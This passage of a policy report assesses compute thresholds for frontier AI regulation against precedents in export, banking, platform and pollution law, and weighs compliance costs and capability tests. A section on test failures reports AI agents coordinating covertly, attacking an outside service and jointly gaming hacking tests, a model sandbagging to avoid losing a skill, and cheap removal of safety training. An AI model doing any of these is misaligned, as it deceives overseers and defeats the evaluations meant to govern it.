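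Clustering made the MTOPS export limits ineffective because they applied to the speed of single machines. A training-compute threshold doesn't have this weakness, since it counts all the operations used to train a model, however many machines share the work. The cluster test in Biden's executive order was more like the MTOPS limits because it also measured speed.

The two kinds of rule also have different aims. An export limit is meant to keep a technology from a foreign government, and it fails once that government can get it elsewhere. A rule that makes developers test their models and report incidents can still do some good when hundreds of companies can train the models it covers, though it becomes more expensive to run. The argument about controllability applies with full force only to AI rules that forbid something, such as the proposed treaties that would ban large training runs.

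The history is mainly useful for showing how officials revise a threshold. Three reports advised officials to study the danger directly, but they kept using market availability because it was easier to determine. AI regulators could likewise raise a threshold simply because too many companies cross it.

### The $50 billion line for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied them to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to meet tougher capital and liquidity standards, undergo stress tests and plan how they could be wound down in an orderly way if they failed. A smaller set of rules applied from $10 billion.

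A bank just below a threshold can avoid the extra rules by not growing. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses this behavior to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that stops at $49 billion gives up the profit it would have earned by growing, so it must expect the rules to cost more than that profit. The paper compares the actual sizes of American banks with the smooth distribution expected without thresholds, then calculates how costly the rules must be to produce the difference. The estimated costs are substantial, but much lower than the banks themselves had reported.

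Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) applied a similar method to French companies in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and an unusually large number of companies stay just below that size. The economists estimated that the rules burden larger companies about as much as a 2.3 percent labour tax would.

If regulators had accurate compute figures for enough models, they could use bunching in the same way to check AI companies' claims about the cost of compliance. This would be harder than with banks, whose natural size changes slowly. The compute a developer needs for a given capability falls several-fold each year, so the smooth distribution used for comparison would keep shifting.

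In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, after years of complaints that the lower threshold covered ordinary regional banks. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, and in 2019 it sorted large banks into categories by size and other signs of risk, such as reliance on short-term funding.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank would have faced stricter cash requirements and earlier stress tests under the rules in place before the asset threshold was raised. Those might not have saved it, since supervisors had also been slow to act on problems they already knew about. But the case shows the danger of raising a threshold because most of the companies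 this exempts look safe. Silicon Valley Bank was the exception because of its rapid growth and dependence on large uninsured deposits, which a threshold based on total assets doesn't measure.

### Counting a platform's users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must adjust the figure to keep it at that share if the population changes by 5 percent or more. No AI threshold is tied by a comparable rule to a quantity that grows.

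Platforms count their own users. They had to publish their first figures by February 17, 2023, and must update them every six months. In April 2023 the Commission used these figures to designate 17 platforms and two search engines. The Commission can also use other information if it doubts a company's count.

The hardest dispute was about whom to count. The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users, but the Act covers only the part of its site where other companies sell their goods. Based on that part's share of sales, Zalando estimated that only about 31 million users counted, which would have put it below the threshold. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could treat all of the site's visitors as users of the regulated part, because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' products.

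The ruling suggests a way to deal with incomplete compute records. If a developer can't separate the operations that count towards a threshold from those that don't, a regulator could count all of them. This would give developers a good reason to keep separate records from the start.

The Digital Markets Act, a related law on competition, presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users and meets a financial test. Companies can rebut this presumption, as they can the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, and some have. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser met the thresholds but were not important gateways for businesses. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the same argument and lost in court in 2024.

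### Tons of pollution

Under the US Clean Air Act, a new factory or power plant generally needs a demanding construction permit if it could emit more than 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons in certain industries. It also needs a separate operating permit starting at 100 tons. Both requirements are based on the plant's potential to emit, meaning the amount it would emit if it ran at full capacity all year.

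A company can lower that figure by accepting a binding limit. Suppose a factory could emit 300 tons a year but expects to emit 150. Its owner can agree to an enforceable cap on operating hours that keeps emissions below 250 tons. Regulators then treat the factory as a "synthetic minor" source, and the owner avoids the larger permit. An AI law could similarly let a developer whose model is just below a threshold agree not to train it further without giving notice. This would help with models that cross the threshold only in post-training.

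The thresholds caused a different problem when the Environmental Protection Agency began regulating greenhouse gases. Congress had chosen 100 and 250 tons with pollutants such as soot and sulphur dioxide in mind, and only large plants emit that much of them. Burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide, so the same thresholds would have covered many ordinary buildings. The agency estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and that the number of sites needing operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

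In 2010 the EPA tried to solve this by setting thresholds of 75,000 and 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court rejected those thresholds in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* in June 2014, holding that an agency can't rewrite a clear number in a statute. It also held that a plant doesn't need these permits solely because of its greenhouse gas emissions.

An American law that fixes a compute threshold could have the same problem if developers adopted a training method that used many more operations without making models more dangerous. Regulators could raise the threshold only if the law allowed it. The FRONTIER Act would allow it, but California's SB 53 does not.

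The ruling did little damage to the agency's climate programme, because the Court let it regulate greenhouse gases at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse-gas emissions from American factories, power plants and other fixed sources. The agency had hoped to cover 86 percent. A law that relied on training compute alone would have no second test like this to fall back on.

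## What crossing a threshold costs, and the objections from start-ups and open-source developers

American banks reported higher costs from the Dodd-Frank rules than their behaviour implied. AI companies and their investors now make similar complaints about compute thresholds. Whether they are right depends first on what a developer must do after crossing a threshold, which can range from answering a government survey to waiting for permission to release a model.

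### From a report to a licence

| Duty | Example | What the developer has to do | What the duty can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Biden's 2023 order | Answer questions about training runs, tests and security | Nothing |
| Published framework | California's SB 53, upper tier | Write its own rules for managing catastrophic risk and follow them | Only what its own rules hold back |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce the risks it finds | Release, if the safeguards aren't ready |
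| Outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Show outsiders that it follows its own safety policies | Usually nothing |
| Licence | Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill | Persuade an agency that the system is safe enough | Everything the licence covers |

Audits vary in how much they burden developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls the Illinois law "not a particularly burdensome bill". The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, went further. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have required large developers to hire a licensed organisation to check them twice a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the draft's maximum penalty at $1 million per day.

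The requirement to obtain a licence is the hardest duty to budget for. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted a new federal agency to issue permits for advanced AI. Mowshowitz, who reviewed its bill, describes the permit decision as a holistic judgement guided by rubrics, with a fast track for some uses. A company can't calculate in advance what it would have to do to get a permit decided that way, or how long the agency would take.

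According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, the former Trump adviser, opposes requiring approval before release because he expects long queues for testing, which would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they face far more regulation than AI companies do. But a restaurant that opens two months late can still serve the same food, while a model that leads its rivals for only six months would lose a third of that time to a two-month queue. The comparison therefore works better for audits and inspections than for prior approval.

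### What the duties might cost

The Commerce Department estimated that the quarterly reports it proposed in 2024 would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, the top of the department's range, each would spend about 330 hours. At an assumed $200 per hour, that would cost each company about $67,000 a year, or about 0.05 percent of the $140 million it takes to train a model with 10^26 operations on the H100 assumptions used earlier.

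The closest figures for a risk-management system come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners. They broke the proposed rules for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, into tasks and priced the working hours. A company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost would be roughly 1 to 3 percent of the cost of a $14 million training run with 10^25 operations. But these figures were not meant for the largest models, and they leave out the expensive work of testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

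The duties now under discussion in Washington would cost much more. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they follow their safety framework, and regularly try to break into their own systems. An outside evaluator would get access to their most capable models and publish a review of the risk report. If this took 25 staff at $400,000 each plus $5 million for the evaluator, both invented figures, it would cost $15 million a year.

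| Company | Yearly spending on AI | Share taken by $15 million of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that trains one model with 10^25 operations | $30 million | 50 percent |
| Developer with a $1 billion research budget | $1 billion | 1.5 percent |
| Leading laboratory | $10 billion | 0.15 percent |

Complying would cost the start-up more than training the model. A small company might need fewer evaluations, since it has fewer models, but it would still have to write a framework, hire specialists and pay an evaluator. These costs depend much more on the duties than on the size of the training run, so two companies above the same threshold can face very different burdens.

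### Proportionality

Under the EU's principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. So if several measures would work equally well, the EU must choose the least burdensome, and even then the burden must not be disproportionate to the aim.

A company challenging the 10^25 threshold could argue that compute is unsuitable because it misses efficient models, or that a simple reporting duty would have been enough. It would probably lose, because the Court of Justice normally strikes down lawmakers' complex technical and economic choices only when they are manifestly inappropriate, and because the AI Act lets a developer rebut the presumption. The company would have a better chance against a particular decision, such as an order to withdraw a model when a filter would have removed the danger. The Act's preamble also says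 that duties should be proportionate to the type of provider and that small companies should have simplified ways to comply.

American courts apply no such general test to economic regulation. A federal law usually survives if Congress had a rational reason for it. Courts can also strike down a state law if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state's own residents. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, drafted a federal statute with this problem in mind. Its findings state that a patchwork of state rules for developers places "undue burdens on interstate commerce", particularly for start-ups and open-source communities. Ball would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. His objection is to the number of different rules a company has to follow, so a single federal threshold would answer it even if that threshold were low.

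### The campaign against SB 1047

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made most of today's objections in 2024. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, as did Meta and OpenAI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded her own AI company, wrote that it would harm universities, small companies and open-source development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill put duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, as well as on developers.

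According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay from that year, an early draft of the bill let developers claim an exemption if they determined that a model couldn't cause massive harm and sent their reasoning to a new state agency. But they had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and opponents warned that engineers could go to prison for misjudging a model. Wiener later removed the agency and the perjury provision, and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

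By August 2024, the bill's cost tests excluded nearly all start-ups, but they had a more plausible worry about its indirect effects. Many of them built products on Meta's free models, and the bill would have covered Meta. If it had made Meta stop releasing its best models, a start-up with no legal duties could still have lost its main supplier, and an exemption for small companies doesn't remove that risk.

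SB 53 passed more easily largely because its duties were lighter. Anthropic endorsed it and praised its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Li had by then co-led the expert group whose report shaped the new bill. AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53* reported that Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality". Both bills set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, so the threshold can't explain why these critics changed their minds.

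### Developers who release their weights

Wiener amended SB 1047's shutdown rule in June 2024 to cover only copies under the developer's control, because a company can't switch off other people's copies of a model once it has published the weights. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not pose unreasonable risks, and critics thought this made it responsible for what other people did with its model.

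An open developer can meet some duties as easily as a closed one. It can write a framework, report a training run and protect the weights from theft until release. It can also test what a determined user could do with the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then tested it. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the level of danger at which its own policy required stronger safeguards.

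Duties that continue after release are harder for open developers to meet. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency could in extreme cases require a company to restrict access to a model already in use, which an open developer couldn't do. Risk assessments under the framework also take "active safeguards" into account, and users can remove an open model's safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass because of its filters while an equally capable open model failed.

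This would be a real disadvantage for open developers, but it also reflects a difference in risk. Officials would be unfair to block an open model that was harmless even without safeguards. But if a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the fact that it can't be recalled is a reason to test it more strictly before release. A compute threshold only determines which models get such a test, and most open models are far too small to reach it.

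Companies that modify open models also object that they may inherit duties for a training run they didn't carry out and know little about. On the wide reading of SB 53, $140,000 of fine-tuning could make a company a frontier developer. Under the heavier duties in the invented example above, its annual compliance costs would then be more than 100 times what it had spent on computing. The EU's one-third rule mostly avoids this problem, and a clause counting only the company's own operations would avoid it completely. The objection is a good reason to define "developer" better, but it has little bearing on whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

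### Falling prices and established companies

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold reaches companies with less money. A training run of 10^25 operations cost $14 million in 2024. If the computing a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since then, the same run costs about $6.3 million in late 2026. At that rate it will cost about $1.3 million in late 2030, which many young companies could raise from investors. By then, a law with only a compute test would apply to companies that nobody had in mind when it passed.

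The incumbency objection is that such a law would protect the companies it was meant to restrain, because they can spread its fixed costs over far more revenue. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting this, calling its approach a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple national standards could protect smaller companies, according to The Decoder. Both men have an interest in the dispute, since Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups and Anthropic competes with them.

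Transformer infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law that they don't expect it to be onerous. That may be right, but a company trying to burden its rivals would support the law too. A better test of whether the law burdens rivals is whether they have to comply with it. The Illinois audit duty applies only to the largest developers, so a start-up wouldn't face it until it became one of them. By then it could afford an audit, and the duty would give it little reason to stop growing.

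Sacks has also argued, according to EconoTimes, that small, focused models put useful pressure on the big laboratories because they are cheaper and faster. He is right, but such models are the least likely to cross a compute threshold. Training Qwen3-8B, for example, took about a sixth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold.

### The federal dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 revived the argument in Washington. It would cover only developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 training operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation.

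In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks responded the next day that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he said the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In his post, he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He repeated the criticism on November 30.

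Sacks's charge depends on whether the bill includes the framework's size condition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the rules "should apply only" to models above 10^25 from companies above the revenue or research line. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026)).

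These statements suggest that the draft exempts small companies, though the clause itself would be stronger evidence. Cimino also said the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. 24/7 Wall St. describes a bill that classifies models above 10^25 as frontier systems, but its description doesn't mention company size. Both accounts could be accurate if the draft, like SB 53, defines a frontier model by compute but puts the main duties only on large developers.

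If the law includes the size condition, Sacks is wrong about ordinary start-ups, because cheaper chips would bring their models over 10^25 but would not give them $500 million in AI revenue. He would still be right about a few fast-growing ones. Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. It could be covered if it trained a large enough model, or if it fine-tuned one and the law counted the original training. If the law lacks the size condition, his "eventually" is fair, because a training run of that size may cost little more than $1 million by 2030.

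The framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, and it suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models come to need less compute. Such a threshold could reach small companies. This appears less likely under the leaked draft, because only Congress could strengthen its rules (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

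Many safety advocates objected that the draft required too little of the companies it covered. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only if the danger was imminent and a federal court agreed. Evaluators would not need a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Crossing the threshold would then cost companies less, but the audits would be less useful. Anthropic has promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

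Sacks would rely on product liability instead, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company would pay for the harm its products cause, but it wouldn't need approval, and there would be no compute threshold. The EU has extended strict liability for defective products to software, under rules that apply from December 9, 2026. But damages for a $1 billion disaster could bankrupt a start-up worth $5 million and still leave the victims mostly unpaid. Because the company can't lose more than it has, the threat of liability also gives it less reason to be careful than the possible harm would justify.

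### Who would be covered

Defenders of compute thresholds say that thresholds protect small developers, because a law without one might apply to anyone who trains a model. In mid-2025, Epoch AI could identify only 12 developers that had probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, which supports this argument. Even the start-ups among those 12 were unusually well funded. Inflection, which trained one of the first four such models, had raised more than $1 billion. If the number of such models grows as forecast, a threshold based on compute alone will give small developers much less protection by 2028.

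Anthropic's size condition would reduce the number of companies covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. That list is probably too short, because NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model on 9 trillion tokens, about 1.8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula, and its research budget is many times $1 billion. Still, the number of companies covered would be closer to ten than to the thousands in Silicon Valley.

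McCandlish replied to Sacks that a 10^25 threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, which is some evidence that the company didn't choose the number to escape regulation. But this doesn't answer the objection that thresholds favor incumbents, because a company with billions in revenue can meet the requirements for ten regulated models more easily than a start-up can for one.

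Three hypothetical companies show how much the result depends on the rest of the definition. The money figures are annual and have stayed the same for three years.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue, all from AI | $10 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| AI research spending | $60 million | $400 million | $2 billion |
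| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| California AB 1 (proposed) | Lower tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not covered | Lowest tier | Middle tier |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Company A is the kind of start-up Sacks says he wants to protect. It would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework, but the EU already presumes that its model poses systemic risk. Company B would also have no obligations under Anthropic's framework, even though its model used ten times as much training compute and the company has $400 million a year to spend on research. The FRONTIER Act would at least require Company B to publish a report on its model and disclose critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a review of the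 Act, describes it as mainly a transparency bill.

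## First filter or final test, and the use of capability evaluations

A law can use a compute threshold as a first filter or as a final test. As a first filter, crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look at the model, and the duties depend on the findings. As a final test, the threshold alone determines whether the full duties apply. A developer that objects to 10^25 operations as a final test might accept the same number as a first filter.

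To tell whether a threshold is a first filter or a final test, it helps to ask whether a model above it is exempt from the duties if it proves harmless, and whether the law can apply to a dangerous model below it.

| Law or proposal | Can a harmless model above the threshold escape? | Can the law reach a dangerous model below it? | Role of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | No, but the main duty was to report | No | First filter |
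| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer rebuts the presumption | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Mixed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, if it fails either of the other two conditions | No | First filter |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Final test for the lower tier, one of two tests for the upper |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not from reporting, but suspension requires a finding of imminent danger | No | Final test for reports, first filter for suspension |
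| Treaty bans on training | No | No | Final test |

Biden's order counts as a filter, even though developers above its threshold could not get an exemption, because the reports it required were themselves the closer scrutiny that a filter is meant to trigger. The EU's presumption is a mixed case, since it works like a final test unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal. Heim and Koessler add that the Code of Practice could use test results to sort the models above 10^25 FLOP, so that only the more dangerous ones would need strong safeguards.

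They favour filters because a regulator can use a crude, easily checked measure to set aside the great majority of models and concentrate on the rest. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk this way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does.

Heim and Koessler allow some exceptions. A law can require precautions such as protection against theft based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They would also accept a compute threshold as a final test if it were high enough to affect only a few rich companies. A threshold of 10^26 met that condition in 2024, but a threshold that developers cross 80 times a year, as Epoch AI's median forecast implies for the end of the decade, would not.

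### The California experts' advice

Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 report for Governor Newsom. They divide thresholds into four types, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as money or compute), the model itself (such as its test scores) or the model's impact (such as its number of users). Laws in other areas already use all four types. For example, American rules on lead in children's products depend on a laboratory test of the product, just as an AI law could depend on a test of the model.

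One recommendation is that lawmakers start with the type of measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to prevent misuse would depend on tests of the abilities people could misuse. But lawmakers also have to consider when each measure becomes available, how hard it is to obtain and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does better on these points than test scores, which arrive later and depend on tests that experts disagree about.

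The report concludes that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as an initial filter. Besides the weaknesses that Heim and Koessler describe, it cites the growing use of compute for inference and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data. Some people who commented on the draft called compute thresholds necessary, while others wanted the experts to dismiss them more firmly.

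SB 53 only partly follows this advice. No test result can exempt a developer from the law or bring a smaller model under it. But a large developer has to follow its own safety framework, and such frameworks usually depend on test results, so California has in effect left the second stage to the companies.

### The case for a single clear line

If compute is the final test, a developer can work out for itself, with almost no effort, whether the full duties apply, while a serious test for dangerous abilities takes specialists weeks. A fixed number also gives officials less opportunity to favour or punish a company.

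Events in Washington in 2026 made the last point more persuasive. The government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 until June 30 and also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It had published no threshold that either company could have used to predict this. In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing such models but kept the document secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

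The argument about cost is weaker. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a precise rule costs a lot to write but little to apply, so it saves the most when it applies to many cases. A speed limit covers millions of drivers, but public estimates put only a handful of models above 10^26 operations. Officials can examine each of those individually, although they would struggle with 80 a year.

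A clear compute threshold can still misclassify a model, as it does with Llama 3.1 405B, and such mistakes matter much more if the resulting duty can stop a release. There is therefore a good case for using a single threshold to decide who must report and submit to testing, but a poor one for using it to decide which models people may use.

### Building a capability trigger

A capability trigger imposes a duty based on what tests show a model can do. Whoever writes one has to choose a dangerous ability, a test for it, the level at which the duty begins, who does the testing and when, and what the duty is. AI companies have made all of these choices in their published safety frameworks.

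OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting volunteers build a weapon. Companies instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or trials in which volunteers write a plan.

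Anthropic ran such a trial on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Volunteers who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average for their plans, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. How dangerous that makes the model is a matter of judgement, because the groups were small and someone with a good plan may still be unable to build a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's danger level, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT Agent two months later. In both cases, the trigger was a failure to show that the model was safe, which catches more of the dangerous models than a rule that requires proof of danger.

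The developers ran most of these tests themselves, but governments contributed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that British and American government testers had early access to the system. The British team found seven "universal attacks", methods that bypass the safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request, and OpenAI fixed them all before release.

Companies have used compute to decide when to test their models. In their early frameworks, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever a model's *effective compute* doubled, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so if a new method makes training three times as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 3 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler recommend against using this measure in law, because researchers have not agreed on how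 to calculate it and an outsider would need to see a company's technical secrets to check it.

Capability triggers can impose stricter duties as a model's abilities grow. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" model needs strong safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might be the first to reach "Critical" for hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. OpenAI paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet new security standards and delayed its release. This is how a capability trigger should work, but OpenAI wrote and applied the rule itself and could change it.

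### The federal test of hacking ability

In 2026 the US government began building a capability trigger. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on secret tests of their hacking ability.

The order imposes no mandatory duties based on the result. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

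The threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Under a compute threshold, a smaller company could at least calculate whether its models exceed it. IAPS, a think tank, noted that the order leaves open which factors will determine the threshold. Secrecy has some justification, because a published hacking test could help people train models to do well or badly on it.

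Because the test focuses on hacking, it would presumably not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan also exempted open models at first. A week later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include them once they reached the frontier. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the best open models trailed closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. Under an exemption, abilities that the government wanted to review would therefore have become freely available within about half a year.

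Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

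A civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models. In May 2026, it agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making such tests compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

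### What can go wrong with the tests

A duty that depends on a finished model's test results comes too late to address dangers that arise during development. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May 2026, caused an internal service outage on July 4 and then attacked Hugging Face. A review just before release would have missed all of this. Developers can test partly trained models, but Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's final abilities unreliable.

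Testers can also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. The OpenAI model that the British institute tested on a simulated company network completed the attack in two of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 80 percent of the time, and one who tries ten times will miss it 11 percent of the time. A real attacker can keep trying, and small changes in the wording of a request can change the result, so a model's failure to complete a task in testing is weak evidence that it is safe.

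Testers of an open model have to consider how other people will modify it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Testers therefore learn little about the versions users will make by testing only the original. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before testing it, which gives a better estimate of what those versions could do.

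Some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, would correctly rank the first as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and people scored 92 percent. This ability matters if a model has a reason to do badly on a test. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 percent on arithmetic questions, but only 34 percent after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove its mathematical ability. A capability trigger creates a similar incentive, because a high score brings restrictions. The experiment was artificial, and it doesn't show how often models deliberately do badly in real safety tests.

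Scores can also be too high. OpenAI's agents had been helping one another finish hacking tests, so a regulator who saw only the scores would have overestimated what one agent could do alone, though the cooperation was a danger in itself.

Capability tests become outdated, just as compute thresholds do. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every exercise in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking problems. Once most new models can do that, the test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from others, and a law that used it as a trigger would cover almost every developer. Officials would need the power to replace the test, which would give them the discretion that supporters of a single clear threshold want to avoid.

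Developers usually control the testing, and those that want to avoid a duty can choose easy tests, make little effort or keep the results to themselves. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for publishing no safety results. A compute threshold would have covered Grok 4 whatever xAI chose to test. Employers similarly decide for themselves whether a New York City law on hiring software applies to them. When researchers checked 391 employers, only 18 had posted the audits that the law requires of those it covers.

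Government testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The Commerce Department's testing centre is supposed to be independent, but in November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials there to report to it informally. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

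### A two-stage rule on three models

Under a two-stage rule, the regulator uses training compute to select models for testing, then uses the results to determine which need the full duties. Suppose a law sets the compute threshold at 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European figure. Anyone planning a larger run has to notify the regulator, protect the model from theft during training and let an outside team test whether it can help with hacking or biological weapons. If the model reaches a set level on either, its developer must add safeguards, undergo audits and report incidents. Otherwise those duties don't apply, and the developer can relax its security.

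Alder and Birch, the two invented models from the section on the EU, fall on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose that Alder is less capable than the leading models, that Birch matches them at hacking, and that a third model, Dogwood, is both very large and dangerous.

| Model | Training compute | Test result | 10^25 as a final test | Capability trigger alone | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
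| Alder | 1.08 × 10^25 | Below the danger level | Full duties | No duties | Security during training, then a test |
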